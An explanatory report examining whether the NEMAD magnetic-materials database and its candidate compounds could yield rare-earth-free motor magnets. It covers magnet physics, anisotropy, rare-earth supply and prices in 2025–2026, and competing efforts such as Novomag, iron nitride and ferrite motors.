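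Atoms swapping positions in a crystal can determine whether a compound makes a good magnet. *Data-driven design of a new class of rare-earth free permanent magnets* (Vishina, Hedlund and Shtender, 2021) reports Co₃Mn₂Ge, a compound found by a computer search through known crystal structures. When the team made it, cobalt and germanium atoms partly shared each other's positions, and the team showed that the magnetism depends critically on the amount of this disorder. A model that receives only the formula can't account for it.

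Other predicted magnets have had mixed fortunes. *Mapping metallic d-wave altermagnetism across the TiNiSi structural family* (2026) lists 22 compounds that calculations predicted to be ferromagnets with one particular crystal structure. It reports that experimenters have made four of them in that structure:

| Compound | Result |
|---|---|
| ZrMnP | Ferromagnetic, with a Curie temperature of 370 K |
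| HfMnP | Ferromagnetic, with a Curie temperature of 320 K |
| NbCrP | Not magnetic |
| ZrFeGe | Magnetism not yet measured |

Two of the three measured compounds were ferromagnets, which is encouraging, but three compounds are far too few to estimate a success rate. For many of the 22 formulas, a second crystal structure has nearly the same calculated energy, so trying to make the predicted magnet could produce a different crystal.

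The closest precedent for NEMAD is a study of cobalt compounds led by Valentin Taufour's group at the University of California, Davis. In *Statistics on the magnetism of cobalt compounds*, Byland, Shi and colleagues surveyed the literature on more than 13,000 compounds in which over a third of the atoms are cobalt. They sorted the compounds by crystal structure, cobalt content, type of magnetic order, ordering temperature and preferred direction of magnetisation.

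Their method used no machine learning. In some structure types, every characterised compound was ferromagnetic. The group looked for members of those types whose magnetism nobody had measured, and predicted that they would be ferromagnetic too. The method starts from compounds known to exist, with known structures, so it avoids two of the problems with a list based on formulas. But it restricts the search to structures already studied, whereas the NEMAD models can make a prediction for any formula.

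The survey pointed to TaCo₂Ga, La₆Co₁₃Bi and Nd₂Co₃. UC Davis' *A new method to accelerate material discovery* (2022) describes the confirmation as electronic calculations followed by synthesis and measurements. The Critical Materials Institute, a research centre funded by the US Department of Energy, reported Curie temperatures of 300 K for TaCo₂Ga and 550 K for La₆Co₁₃Bi in *Discovery of new high Curie temperature ferromagnets from database analysis* (2021).

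The group also used the survey to look for known ferromagnets whose preferred direction of magnetisation was unknown, a property that NEMAD's first version doesn't record. They chose MgCo₂, made it, and confirmed that at room temperature its magnetisation aligns most easily along a single crystal axis.

TaCo₂Ga is the New Hampshire team's candidate TaAlCo₂ with gallium in place of aluminum. The Davis measurement was public more than three years before the NEMAD preprint. Of the two new ferromagnets, only La₆Co₁₃Bi would pass the 500 K threshold, and it contains lanthanum, a rare earth.

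## What must a magnet do in an electric car motor?

The New Hampshire team chose its 25 candidates for their high predicted Curie temperatures, but a motor magnet also needs other properties. Iron stays magnetic up to about 1,043 K but makes a poor permanent magnet. Car motors mostly use magnets based on Nd₂Fe₁₄B, a compound of neodymium, iron and boron that loses its magnetic order at only about 585 K.

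In the usual kind of motor, the permanent magnets sit in the rotor, the part that turns. Copper windings around the rotor carry a changing current, and their magnetic field pulls the magnets round. The magnets produce their field without any current, so stronger ones allow a smaller and more efficient motor. But the windings' field sometimes opposes the magnets' field, especially at high speed, when the controller does this deliberately so that the motor can spin faster.

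The magnets also get hot. They run at about 450 K (177 °C) in hybrid vehicles, according to *Micromagnetics of rare-earth efficient permanent magnets* (Fischbacher, Kovacs and colleagues, 2018), and at 160 to 200 °C in electric cars and trains, according to *Perspective and Prospects for Rare Earth Permanent Magnets* (Coey, 2020). At 450 K, Nd₂Fe₁₄B is about 135 K below its Curie temperature. A compound that only just passed the team's 500 K threshold would be 50 K below its own, which is probably too little for a car motor even if its other properties were ideal.

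### The energy product

Engineers compare magnets by their maximum energy product, which is twice the energy a magnet can store in the field around it, per unit of its own volume.

A magnet's poles also create a field inside the magnet, which points against its magnetisation. The strength of this demagnetising field depends on the magnet's shape, through a number N that is close to 0 for a long needle and close to 1 for a thin plate. Let Js be the saturation polarisation, which is the magnetisation in tesla when all the moments point the same way. The opposing field H and the total flux density B inside the magnet are then

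H = N Js/μ₀

B = (1 − N) Js

where μ₀ is a constant, 1.257 × 10⁻⁶ in standard units. Multiplying the two gives

BH = N(1 − N) Js²/μ₀

This is zero for both the needle and the plate, and largest when N is ½:

(BH)max = Js²/4μ₀

Fischbacher and colleagues work out that a block twice as wide as it is high has roughly the right shape, and many modern magnets look like this.

*Permanent Magnets Based on Hard Ferrite Ceramics* lists a saturation polarisation of 1.61 T for Nd₂Fe₁₄B. The limit is therefore 1.61²/(4 × 1.257 × 10⁻⁶), or about 516 kilojoules per cubic metre (kJ/m³). Real magnets of this type reach 240 to 415 kJ/m³, according to *Exploring Sintered Fe-(Ce, Nd)-B with High Degree of Cerium Substitution*. They fall short of the limit partly because some of their volume isn't Nd₂Fe₁₄B and their grains aren't perfectly aligned.

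The same source gives at most 33 kJ/m³ for cheap ferrite magnets. These contain no rare earths, and manufacturers make about a million tonnes of them a year, compared with 140,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets by Coey's count. But a ferrite magnet needs roughly 7 to 13 times the volume to store the same energy in its field. Researchers looking for rare-earth-free magnets therefore mostly want one that is much stronger than ferrite and still affordable.

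The formula applies only to magnets that can withstand their own demagnetising field. Iron can't, so it doesn't reach the 920 kJ/m³ that the formula gives for its saturation polarisation of 2.15 T. That energy product would be far above the limit for Nd₂Fe₁₄B.

### Coercivity and anisotropy

A magnetic material contains many small regions called domains, and within each one the magnetic moments point the same way. *Ab Initio Magnetic Properties of Rare-Earth Lean Nd-based Hard Magnets* (Erdmann, 2022) describes a standard test in which a strong outside field first lines up all the domains. In a good magnet, most of them stay aligned when the field returns to zero. The experimenter then applies an increasing field in the opposite direction. The magnetisation reaches zero when half of the domains point each way, and the field at which this happens is called the coercivity.

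When the demagnetising factor N is ½, the demagnetising field is half the magnetisation, so the coercivity, in tesla, must exceed half the saturation polarisation, Js/2. Iron would need a coercivity above about 1.07 T, but soft, well-annealed iron has only about 0.0001 T (one oersted). A compact block of it loses nearly all its magnetisation as soon as the external field is removed. This is why early magnet makers used long bars and horseshoes, which have a small N.

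Strong coercivity usually starts with magnetic anisotropy. Nd₂Fe₁₄B has one preferred axis, and turning the magnetisation away from it by an angle θ costs an energy per unit volume of

E = K₁ sin²θ

where K₁ is the anisotropy constant. To reverse, the magnetisation has to pass through 90°, where the cost is K₁. If all the moments in a perfect particle turned together, the opposing field needed to reverse them would be

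ideal coercivity = 2K₁μ₀/Js

in tesla. *Permanent Magnets Based on Hard Ferrite Ceramics* (2023) gives K₁ as 4.9 megajoules per cubic metre (MJ/m³) for Nd₂Fe₁₄B and 0.048 MJ/m³ for iron. The ideal coercivities are then 7.7 T and 0.056 T. Even a perfect particle of iron falls short of the required 1.07 T by a factor of about 19.

Real magnets never reach the ideal value, because reversal starts at a weak spot and spreads. Fischbacher and colleagues simulated a Nd₂Fe₁₄B magnet made of 64 tiny grains and added the causes one at a time. They used a slightly lower K₁ of 4.3 MJ/m³. The values from the third row down follow from the correction factors they report:

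| Effect added | Coercivity |
|---|---|
| None (ideal value) | 6.7 T |
| Grains not perfectly aligned | 4.8 T |
| Weakly magnetic layer between the grains | 3.2 T |
| The magnet's own demagnetising field | 2.9 T |
| Random jolts from heat, at room temperature | 2.6 T |

Coey writes that it usually takes many years of work to reach even 20% to 30% of the ideal value. Suppose a developer can count on a quarter of it. The magnet then has to satisfy

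¼ × 2K₁μ₀/Js > Js/2

which rearranges to a simple test of magnetic hardness:

κ = √(K₁μ₀/Js²) > 1

For Nd₂Fe₁₄B, K₁μ₀ is 6.16 and Js² is 2.59, so κ is √2.38, or 1.54. For iron, K₁μ₀ is 0.060 and Js² is 4.62, so κ is √0.013, or about 0.11. Coey calls materials with κ below 0.1 soft and those with κ between 0.1 and 1 semi-hard, so iron is just inside the semi-hard range.

| Material | Curie temperature | Js | K₁ | κ | Limit on energy product |
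|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 1,044 K | 2.15 T | 0.048 MJ/m³ | 0.11 | 920 kJ/m³ |
| Fe₅PB₂ | 655 K | 1.09 T | 0.65 MJ/m³ | 0.83 | 238 kJ/m³ |
| Nd₂Fe₁₄B | 588 K | 1.61 T | 4.9 MJ/m³ | 1.54 | 516 kJ/m³ |

*Magnetocrystalline anisotropy of Fe5PB2 and its alloys with Co and 5d elements* (2018) studies Fe₅PB₂, which contains no rare earth, has a preferred axis of magnetization, and stays magnetic to a higher temperature than Nd₂Fe₁₄B. It would easily pass the New Hampshire team's 500 K test, but its κ of 0.83 makes it only semi-hard. (The paper gives 0.69, the value before taking the square root.) Cobalt has the highest Curie temperature of any element, but its κ is only 0.45.

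A high κ does not guarantee a useful magnet either. Hematite, a common iron oxide, easily passes the test because its magnetisation is tiny, which makes Js² tiny too, but its field is also very weak. Coey therefore adds a minimum saturation polarisation of 0.4 T, while admitting the exact figure is arbitrary.

### Why hot motors need dysprosium and terbium

In Nd₂Fe₁₄B, iron provides most of the magnetisation and neodymium most of the anisotropy (Chen, 2025, *Decoding the bonding in Nd2Fe14B*). Neodymium's magnetic electrons form a lopsided cloud, and the electric charges of the neighbouring atoms favour one orientation of that cloud. The atom's magnetic moment turns with the cloud, so it also tends to point in one direction.

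This arrangement works less well in the heat. Neodymium's moments are only weakly coupled magnetically to iron's, according to *Anisotropy of exchange stiffness based on atomic-scale magnetic properties* (2018). Rising temperature therefore disorders neodymium's moments sooner, and the anisotropy falls faster than the magnetisation. A plain neodymium magnet has a coercivity of about 1.2 T at room temperature. *Grain boundary restructuring and La/Ce/Y application in Nd–Fe–B magnets* describes this as too low for electric cars and wind turbines, because so much of it is lost when the magnet heats up.

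Some of the magnetisation lost on heating returns when the magnet cools. But if the coercivity drops below the opposing field, some domains reverse and stay reversed. Only a strong outside field can restore them, and applying one to a magnet inside a finished car motor isn't practical. Coey notes that suppliers often heat their magnets to about 50 K above the intended operating range so that most of this loss happens before sale.

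Manufacturers raise the coercivity by replacing some of the neodymium with dysprosium or terbium, which increase the anisotropy. Fischbacher and colleagues report that magnets with about 10% dysprosium by weight can keep a coercivity above 1 T at 450 K. But the moments of dysprosium and terbium point against those of iron, so each added atom reduces the magnetisation. Both metals are also much scarcer than neodymium. Coey estimates that around 2011, when they made up about 5% of the weight of high-temperature magnets, they doubled the cost of the raw materials.

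Magnet makers have since learned to use less dysprosium. Magnetic reversal tends to start at the surfaces of the grains, so makers can let dysprosium seep in along their boundaries and strengthen only the outer layer of each grain. Smaller grains also help, and manufacturers can now use powders with particles about a micrometre across. *High coercivity permanent magnets without reliance on scarce elements* reviews similar ways to improve the boundaries without adding scarce metals. These methods reduce the need for the most troublesome rare earths without requiring a new magnetic compound.

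### Rare-earth supply in 2025 and 2026

China mines most of the world's rare earths and refines more than 90% of them, according to the newsletter Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, China began requiring case-by-case export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium. That requirement was still in force in December 2026.

In October 2025, China announced much broader controls, which added five more rare earths and would have covered some products made abroad with Chinese material. It suspended them after trade talks with the United States. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported on 9 November 2026 that the government had extended the suspension by two months. It now runs until 10 January 2027, and Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls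 until January 10* (2026) links the extension to negotiations over a wider trade deal.

Neodymium is on neither list. The licences apply to the metals that let neodymium magnets withstand heat, and to samarium, the basis of the main alternative for very hot conditions. A carmaker could avoid much of the licensing by using a neodymium magnet that needs no dysprosium or terbium. But it would still depend on China for most of its neodymium, and China could require licences for that too.

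Prices have moved in both directions. In July 2026, Li (2026), in *China rare-earth price dip ends seven-quarter rally*, reported that China's largest suppliers had cut their price for rare-earth concentrate for the first time in eight quarters, although supply remained tight. Shanghai Metals Market's *Off-Season Dragged Down Rare Earth Prices in May* (2026) gives these average prices inside China, in yuan per kilogram:

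| Oxide | 30 April 2026 | 29 May 2026 | 2 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praseodymium–neodymium | 772.5 | 687.5 | 700.5 |
| Dysprosium | 1,375 | 1,230 | 1,240 |

The price of dysprosium oxide rose about 23% from early June to mid-November, according to *稀土重稀土涨价加速 物理AI催化磁材新需求*, from the Chinese finance portal 中财网 (2026). That implies a price of roughly 1,500 yuan. So Potier's description of the metals as expensive and increasingly difficult to obtain is fair, at least for dysprosium and terbium.

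### Cubic crystals and costly metals among the candidates

Fifteen of the 22 ferromagnetic candidates that the team named in the first version have the proportions of Heusler compounds, counting LiFeRh₂ and the four-element VFeCoGe. The standard Heusler crystal is cubic. A cube looks the same along each of its three edges, so no single direction can be preferred. In iron, which is also cubic, the magnetisation can turn from one edge to the next by crossing an energy barrier of only K₁/4, or 0.012 MJ/m³. The barrier in Nd₂Fe₁₄B is about 400 times as high. Coey points out that all rare-earth permanent magnets have crystals with a single main axis.

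Co₂MnSi, the best-known compound on the list, has a saturation polarisation of about 1.3 T, calculated from its magnetic moment and the size of its crystal's repeating unit. Its energy product could therefore in theory reach about 330 kJ/m³. But for κ to exceed 1, K₁ would have to be at least 1.3 MJ/m³, more than 25 times the value for iron. No ordinary cubic compound of light metals comes close to that, so Co₂MnSi is unsuitable as a motor magnet.

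Some Heusler compounds stretch along one edge, which gives them a preferred axis. The formula alone isn't enough to rule this out for the less familiar candidates, but the Materials Project lists a crystal structure for each of its compounds. The team could have used these structures to remove the cubic compounds before publishing its list.

Cost is another obstacle. Coey suggests that a magnet meant to fill the gap between ferrites and neodymium magnets should cost no more than a dollar per joule of magnetic energy. Even a perfect Co₂MnSi magnet would have an energy product of at most about 45 joules per kilogram, so it should cost no more than about $45 per kilogram. The compound is 59% cobalt by weight, and at the 2018 cobalt price that Coey gives, $70 per kilogram, the cobalt alone would cost about $41. However, Coey reports that cobalt prices ranged from $20 to $110 per kilogram over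 the preceding ten years.

Cobalt, which would replace neodymium in 16 of the team's 22 named candidates, has also had supply problems. By 1979, unrest in Zaire, which then produced about 90% of the world's cobalt, had driven the price up sixfold in two years. The search for magnets without cobalt led to the discovery in 1982 of Nd₂Fe₁₄B, the compound used in neodymium magnets.

Three more contain rhodium or palladium, which, like platinum, are among the most expensive metals. LiFeRh₂ is 77% rhodium by weight, and Fe₃RhN and Fe₃PdN are each more than a third rhodium and palladium, respectively. Coey rules out platinum and similar metals for bulk magnets on price alone, although makers of data-storage devices can afford them in thin films.

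That leaves AlFe₃C, Ba(FeO₂)₂ and Li₂Fe₁₂P₇, which contain cheaper elements. AlFe₃C is normally cubic, so it has no single main axis, and Ba(FeO₂)₂ may not be a ferromagnet. Li₂Fe₁₂P₇ may be the most interesting candidate for a permanent magnet among the 22, because it has the proportions of a known family of hexagonal phosphides, which have a single main axis. Someone would still have to make it and measure its anisotropy. The revised list of 25 may include better candidates that aren't among these 22.

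### From a compound to a working magnet

A compound can have all the right magnetic properties and still be hard to make into a strong magnet. Sm₂Fe₁₇N₃, a compound of samarium, iron and nitrogen, has a higher Curie temperature than Nd₂Fe₁₄B, stronger anisotropy and a similar magnetisation. But it decomposes at about 600 °C, so manufacturers can't sinter it (press the powder and heat it until the grains fuse into a solid block). Instead they bind the powder with plastic, which takes up space without adding any magnetism. Coey reports that none of the resulting magnets with aligned grains exceeds 200 kJ/m³, and that production is less than 1% of that of neodymium magnets.

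A crystal can also change structure well below its Curie temperature. Cobalt has a single preferred axis at room temperature. Above 422 °C it becomes cubic and loses that axis, though it stays ferromagnetic up to more than 1,100 °C. A model that predicts only Curie temperatures would not predict this change.

Even a flawless single crystal is useless as a magnet because, Coey explains, once its magnetization starts to reverse at one point, the reversal spreads through the whole crystal. Magnet makers therefore need many small, aligned grains with thin barriers between them. Developers find the right recipe mainly by trial and error, which Coey says takes decades for each new material. *The 2014 Magnetism Roadmap* (2014) adds that mechanical strength, electrical behaviour and corrosion resistance can also decide which magnet an engineer chooses. Neodymium magnets corrode easily and often need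 a protective coating, so a rival doesn't have to be perfect in every respect.

### What NEMAD can and can't tell a magnet designer

| Requirement | First version of NEMAD |
|---|---|
| Curie temperature well above 450 K | Recorded |
| Large magnetisation | Recorded, but without the temperature of the measurement |
| Strong anisotropy | Not recorded |
| High coercivity in a hot motor | Coercivity recorded, but without temperature or grain structure |
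| High energy product | Not recorded |
| Stability and resistance to corrosion | Not recorded |
| Affordable ingredients | Not recorded, but the formula lists the elements |

The missing anisotropy matters most, because nobody can calculate κ without it. The space group column partly makes up for this. Crystallographers number the 230 space groups by symmetry. Groups 75 to 194 have a single main axis, and groups 195 to 230 are cubic. A user looking for permanent magnets could keep only the single-axis entries, then remove those with rare earths or precious metals. Many entries have no space group, so this would discard some usable compounds, but the remaining list would be much more useful than one sorted by Curie temperature.

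A measured coercivity can partly make up for the missing anisotropy data. If an entry has a high coercivity near room temperature, the material must have some source of resistance to demagnetisation. A low coercivity is harder to interpret, since it may only mean the experimenter tested a large crystal or a poorly prepared sample.

Itani and colleagues suggest that others could adapt their prediction method to coercivity and saturation magnetisation. This seems realistic for saturation magnetisation, which depends mainly on the compound. For coercivity, *Coercivity-Aware Machine Learning Discovery of Rare-Earth-Free Soft Magnetic Alloys* reports that adding general properties of the elements to the inputs of a model trained on NEMAD didn't improve its predictions. It also cites an earlier study of iron-based soft magnets, in which a model given details of how each sample was treated reached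 an R² of 0.76, against about 0.59 for the NEMAD model. The two studies used different materials and tests, but it makes sense that information about processing would help.

Researchers could also calculate the anisotropy of promising compounds. In *Machine Learning Model for Nd2Fe14B-Based Permanent Magnets*, Enns, Körner and colleagues (2026) calculated K₁ and the magnetisation for 2,718 variants of Nd₂Fe₁₄B, then trained a fairly simple model that predicted both well for most substitutions. They acknowledge that keeping the crystal at a fixed size can make the calculated K₁ too low by several MJ/m³, so they use the results only to compare variants. Coey warns that calculations can also overestimate anisotropy by as much as a factor of four. Because κ depends on the square root of K₁, a fourfold overestimate would double κ, so a compound with a calculated κ of 1.5 might really have 0.75.

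### Would new magnets make electric cars cheaper?

In Potier's announcement, Itani says that faster discovery of sustainable magnetic materials can reduce dependence on rare earths and "lower the cost of electric vehicles and renewable-energy systems". The claim about cost is weak even if someone finds a good substitute, because a car contains so little rare-earth metal.

Fischbacher and colleagues put the average at 1.25 kg of high-performance magnets per hybrid or electric vehicle. If a quarter of that weight is neodymium and praseodymium, and 5% is dysprosium, making the magnets takes about 0.36 kg of praseodymium–neodymium oxide and 0.07 kg of dysprosium oxide. At about 700 and 1,500 yuan per kilogram, respectively, the oxides cost about 360 yuan ($50). Buyers outside China may pay considerably more, refining and manufacturing add to the cost, and cars with several motors use more magnets.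 But even at the peak prices of 2011, which Coey gives as $550 per kilogram for neodymium and $3,350 for dysprosium, the metals would cost about $380 per vehicle.

A substitute would cost money too, and if it were weaker than a neodymium magnet, the motor would need more magnet material and probably more copper and steel. That could easily cancel a saving of $50. A wind turbine without a gearbox uses about 400 kg of magnets per megawatt. With the same mixture and prices, the oxides would cost around $17,000 per megawatt, a small fraction of what the turbine costs to build and install.

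The argument about dependence is much stronger. A carmaker that can't obtain a $50 ingredient can't finish the motor, so a secure supply may be worth far more than the price of the metals. NEMAD could help researchers find overlooked compounds with a high Curie temperature, a single main axis and affordable ingredients. The team's published screening tested only for a high Curie temperature.

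## What other searches for rare-earth-free magnets are under way?

NEMAD starts from measurements in published papers, while other groups start from calculated crystal structures, AI predictions tied to laboratory work, or compounds that chemists have known for decades. Work on these long-known compounds has come closest to a product.

| Search | Starting point | Results by December 2026 | How near to a usable magnet |
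|---|---|---|---|
| NEMAD | Measurements in papers | 25 ferromagnetic candidates | No known samples made because of it |
| Ames model (2023) | Measured Curie temperatures, atomic and electronic features | Predictions for cerium–zirconium–iron alloys | Laboratory samples |
| Novomag | Computer search over crystal structures | More than 300 iron-based compounds | Mostly calculations |
| Houston and Rice | AI predictions and synthesis | A research grant | Just beginning |
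| Iron nitride | A long-known compound | A few tons of magnets a year | Customers testing samples, factory due in 2027 |

### Ames National Laboratory

Ames, a US government laboratory in Iowa, published a model for predicting Curie temperatures in 2023, a year before the first version of NEMAD. According to Burganova and colleagues, it was a random forest trained on measurements of rare-earth compounds. Abedi Orang and colleagues give its R² as about 0.95 and its mean absolute error as about 59 K. The revised NEMAD model has a similar error, 56 K, but a lower R², 0.87. The Ames model's R² may be higher because its test compounds had a wider spread of temperatures or because it made fewer very large errors.

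Ames then tested its model on new alloys. Andriy Palasyuk, a scientist there, suggested combining cerium, zirconium and iron, and made and measured the alloys with a colleague, Tyler Del Rose. Ames National Laboratory's *Researchers use AI to find new magnetic materials without critical elements* calls the predictions successful but gives no temperatures. Cerium is a cheap and plentiful rare earth, so these alloys would reduce the use of scarce metals but would still contain rare earths.

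In June 2026, Ames National Laboratory announced a broader plan in *Ames Lab scientist provides AI-driven roadmap for future permanent magnet design*. The announcement describes an article by Prashant Singh, who also worked on the 2023 model. Singh proposes using physics-based models, large numbers of simulations and AI tools to choose compounds before anyone makes them. Researchers could ask the system design questions and include the price and availability of each metal. The announcement names no new compound.

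Singh argues that a model trained only on data can make predictions only within the range of that data, while one that includes the underlying physics can search more widely. The evidence from NEMAD fits the claim about data-only models. When Burganova and colleagues tested their models on the least familiar compounds, R² for Néel temperatures fell to 0.12. The claim about physics is less certain, because physics-based calculations can also be wrong. For Co₂TaAl, a calculation by Rambabu and colleagues was about 300 K too high, nearly as far off as the New Hampshire predictions. Ames also relies partly on proprietary data, so outsiders will find its models harder to check than NEMAD's.

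### Novomag and the search over crystal structures

Novomag contains compounds that nobody may ever have made. *Novomag magnetic materials database* (2025) lists 3,826 entries, including more than 300 iron-based magnets without rare earths. Groups at the University of Texas at Austin, Iowa State University and the University of Nebraska–Lincoln found these with an adaptive genetic algorithm, a search method that borrows the idea of natural selection. In outline, it works like this:

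1. The researchers choose the elements and their proportions, and the software generates many random arrangements of the atoms.
2. It lets the atoms in each arrangement settle into nearby low-energy positions and calculates the energy.
3. It discards the arrangements with the highest energies.
4. It makes new arrangements by joining part of one survivor to part of another, and repeats the process until the lowest energy stops falling.

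Density functional theory is too slow to run on every arrangement of atoms in such a search, so the software uses a quick, approximate formula for the forces between atoms. It periodically runs density functional theory on the best few structures and adjusts the formula to match, which is the "adaptive" part of the method.

The search selects low-energy crystal structures, so the researchers have to calculate the magnetic properties of those structures separately. Unlike the New Hampshire screening, the search can find structures that are missing from every existing database.

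The resulting compounds are "stable" only in a narrow sense. Novomag starts with the formation energy. For a compound of *m* atoms of A and *n* atoms of B, this is, per atom,

E_f = [E(AₘBₙ) − mE(A) − nE(B)]/(m + n)

A negative formation energy means that a compound has less energy than its separate elements, but it could still break up into other compounds. Suppose AB has a formation energy of −0.30 electronvolts per atom and A₃B has −0.10. Four atoms of A₃B could become two atoms of A and one unit of AB. That mixture averages −0.15 electronvolts per atom, which is 0.05 lower than A₃B. On a graph of formation energy against composition, the lowest-energy compounds and mixtures form a boundary called the convex hull. AB is on the hull and counts as stable, while A₃B is above it and counts as metastable.

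A metastable compound can last indefinitely if its atoms can't easily rearrange, as diamond does. *Novomag magnetic materials database* uses the distance above the hull to estimate how likely a compound is to exist. But the hull includes only the compounds that someone has calculated, so a later discovery can make a "stable" compound metastable. The basic calculation also applies at absolute zero, and it doesn't show how to make the compound.

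For a magnet designer, Novomag's main advantage over NEMAD is that it includes magnetic anisotropy. The anisotropy value is the calculated energy with the magnetisation along one crystal axis, *a*, minus the energy with it along another, *c*, so a large positive value means that the magnetisation strongly prefers *c* to *a*. These values need the same caution as other calculated anisotropies.

*Accelerated discovery and design of Fe-Co-Zr magnets with tunable magnetic anisotropy* (2025) combined a graph neural network with density functional theory to search for magnetic compounds of iron, cobalt and zirconium. It found nine new stable compounds and 81 metastable ones within 0.1 electronvolts per atom of the convex hull. Adjusting one of the compounds produced Fe₅Co₁₈Zr₆, which has a calculated anisotropy constant K₁ of 1.1 MJ/m³.

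That value sets a rough limit on its usefulness. The hardness test for a compact magnet, κ > 1, requires Js² to be less than K₁μ₀. Putting this into the formula for the energy product gives

(BH)max < K₁/4

or 275 kJ/m³ for Fe₅Co₁₈Zr₆. A magnet near that limit would fill the gap between ferrite and the best neodymium magnets. However, the compound is more than half cobalt by weight, and these figures are predictions.

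Novomag is easy to confuse with Novamag, an older database. According to *Database of novel magnetic materials for high-performance permanent magnet development* (2019), Novamag's developers also used an adaptive genetic algorithm, and they calculated the effect of stretching cubic crystals along one axis.

### New grants that pair AI with synthesis

Several new US projects bring together people who predict compounds and people who make them. In September 2026, KWBU reported on one at the University of Houston and Rice University (*UH, Rice professors receive nearly $3M grant from Department of Energy*). The grant is $2.9 million over three years (Rice University, *Rice brings AI expertise to DOE-backed search for next-generation magnets*) and comes from ARPA-E, the Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research.

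The project looks for magnets among borides and carbides, compounds that contain boron or carbon. Jakoah Brgoch, a chemist at Houston, leads it, and Energy Capital HTX lists a Houston start-up, Newfound Materials, among the partners. The choice of materials has a good precedent in Nd₂Fe₁₄B, which also contains boron. But the team wants to surpass neodymium magnets, which is much harder than beating ferrite. There are no results to compare with NEMAD's yet because the grant has only just been announced.

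Iowa State University and Ames National Laboratory have a similar ARPA-E grant of $2.7 million. Their project, MAGNUMS, also aims to develop magnets that outperform the strongest neodymium magnets. According to the laboratory's *AI-powered hunt for stronger magnets*, machine-learning tools will screen compounds quickly, and experimenters will make and test the most promising ones.

Another project, led by Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute with Ames National Laboratory as a partner, uses AI to improve neodymium magnets. It aims to avoid heavy rare earths such as dysprosium, but manufacturers would still depend on neodymium. Ames describes a planned platform that will combine data from papers, databases and experiments, and connect manufacturing conditions with a magnet's structure and performance. This platform could help with the part of magnet design that NEMAD covers worst, since NEMAD's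 first version has no fields for heat treatment or grain size.

### Iron nitride

Iron nitride, Fe₁₆N₂, contains only iron and nitrogen, which are both cheap and abundant. Chemists have known about the compound since the 1950s. Jian-Ping Wang, a professor at the University of Minnesota, has worked on magnetic materials for more than two decades and co-founded Niron Magnetics to make commercial magnets from it.

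The compound is attractive because its magnetisation is very large. McKenzie's *Powering the green economy* gives an energy product of 1,150 kJ/m³ and a Curie temperature of 540 °C. The energy product is a theoretical limit. By the K₁/4 rule, a compact magnet would need an anisotropy constant of at least 4.6 MJ/m³ to reach it, almost as high as that of Nd₂Fe₁₄B. The Curie temperature is also misleading, because the compound decomposes well below 540 °C.

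This decomposition also makes manufacturing difficult, because Niron can't fuse the grains at high temperature as makers of neodymium magnets do. Frank Johnson, Niron's chief technology officer, told Chemical Engineering that the company converts iron oxide nanoparticles to iron nitride, aligns the particles, and presses them into a dense magnet.

E-Mobility Engineering's *Freedom from rare earth magnets?* estimates that a practical iron nitride magnet would have a remanence (leftover magnetisation) of 1 to 1.5 T. That would limit its energy product to about 200 to 450 kJ/m³, still as good as many neodymium magnets if the coercivity were high enough, but the article says the coercivity is lower than neodymium's. It also shows a design for a Toyota Prius motor that is 10–15% shorter than one with neodymium magnets and uses 10–15% less magnet by mass, though a design is weaker evidence than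 a bench test.

In February 2024, magnet consultant John Ormerod told Fastmarkets that the industry was waiting for Niron to publish data sheets (*Niron Magnetics gets $25 million to develop rare earth-free magnet*). He thought iron nitride's lower resistance to demagnetisation made it "an unlikely candidate" for the motor that drives an electric car. It could still suit loudspeakers, pumps and other devices with weaker opposing fields.

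Niron's chief executive gave Congress a much more favourable account in *Testimony of Jonathan Rowntree* (Rowntree, 2025). He said that customer and third-party tests had confirmed "superior thermal stability" and competitive magnetic strength, but he gave no measurements. A magnet could have both qualities and still have too little coercivity for a hot car motor.

Niron Magnetics is producing magnets, but on a very small scale. Its pilot plant has a capacity of 5 tons a year, according to Chemical Engineering. That would supply about 4,000 cars a year at the average of 1.25 kg of magnets per vehicle, assuming each car needed the same weight of iron nitride magnets as of neodymium magnets. On its website, the company says the plant makes magnets and supplies samples to customers.

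The next factory, in Sartell, Minnesota, is designed to make 1,500 tons a year. Chemical Engineering had reported that it would reach this output by 2026, but Newsroom America's *Niron Magnetics to Build $1.8 Billion Rare-Earth-Free Magnet Plant in Dothan* (2026) puts the opening in 2027. Niron Magnetics (2026) reports that it celebrated the raising of the building's steel frame in September 2026. A third plant, in Dothan, Alabama, would make 10,000 tons a year. Construction would start in 2028 and production in 2029. Rowntree estimates that the US uses roughly 50,000 tons of rare-earth magnets a year, so Sartell could match about 3% of that tonnage and Dothan another 20%.

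General Motors, Stellantis and Samsung have invested in Niron Magnetics, and Leggett (2026) reported in *Honda invests in US-based rare-earth-free magnet company* that Honda had too. In August 2026, the US government offered a conditional loan of up to $150 million for the Sartell plant, as Lewerenz (2026) reported in *Niron Magnetics Lands Up to $150 Million Federal Loan Commitment*. The companies' investments are good evidence that they see a market, but weaker evidence about car motors, because a carmaker can use magnets in many other parts of a vehicle and may invest only to have the option of using them later.

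### Motors that work with ferrite

Engineers can also avoid rare earths by redesigning the motor around a weaker magnet. Danyang Cui, a researcher at University West in Sweden, showed in a doctoral thesis that motors with ferrite magnets can perform about as well as today's motors. A physical prototype confirmed the computer simulations, according to Evertiq's *Hennes forskning kan innebära slutet för sällsynta jordartsmetaller* (2026). By late 2023, the manufacturer Proterial had built a 100-kilowatt ferrite prototype suitable for electric vehicles, McKenzie reports.

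Tesla has gone beyond a prototype. *Tesla's new rare-earth-free EV motor is a big deal* (Dow, 2026) describes a motor without rare earths in the company's Cybercab. When Tesla announced plans for such a motor in 2023, the experts willing to speculate all guessed that it would use ferrite, according to an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by StatNano (2023).

McKenzie considers ferrite the most promising alternative because it is already available. Another option is induction motors, which have no permanent magnets but tend to be bigger and heavier. Neither approach needs a new compound, so a database such as NEMAD is of little use for them.

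### Has anyone found a new permanent magnet since 1982?

In the university's announcement, Potier writes that "no new permanent magnet has been discovered" from the many known magnetic compounds. Taken literally, that is wrong, even if the count starts after Nd₂Fe₁₄B:

| Material | Contains a rare earth? | History |
|---|---|---|
| Sm₂Fe₁₇N₃ | Yes | Discovered in 1990; on sale, with less than 1% of neodymium magnets' production |
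| Iron nitride | No | Known since the 1950s; now in pilot production as a magnet |
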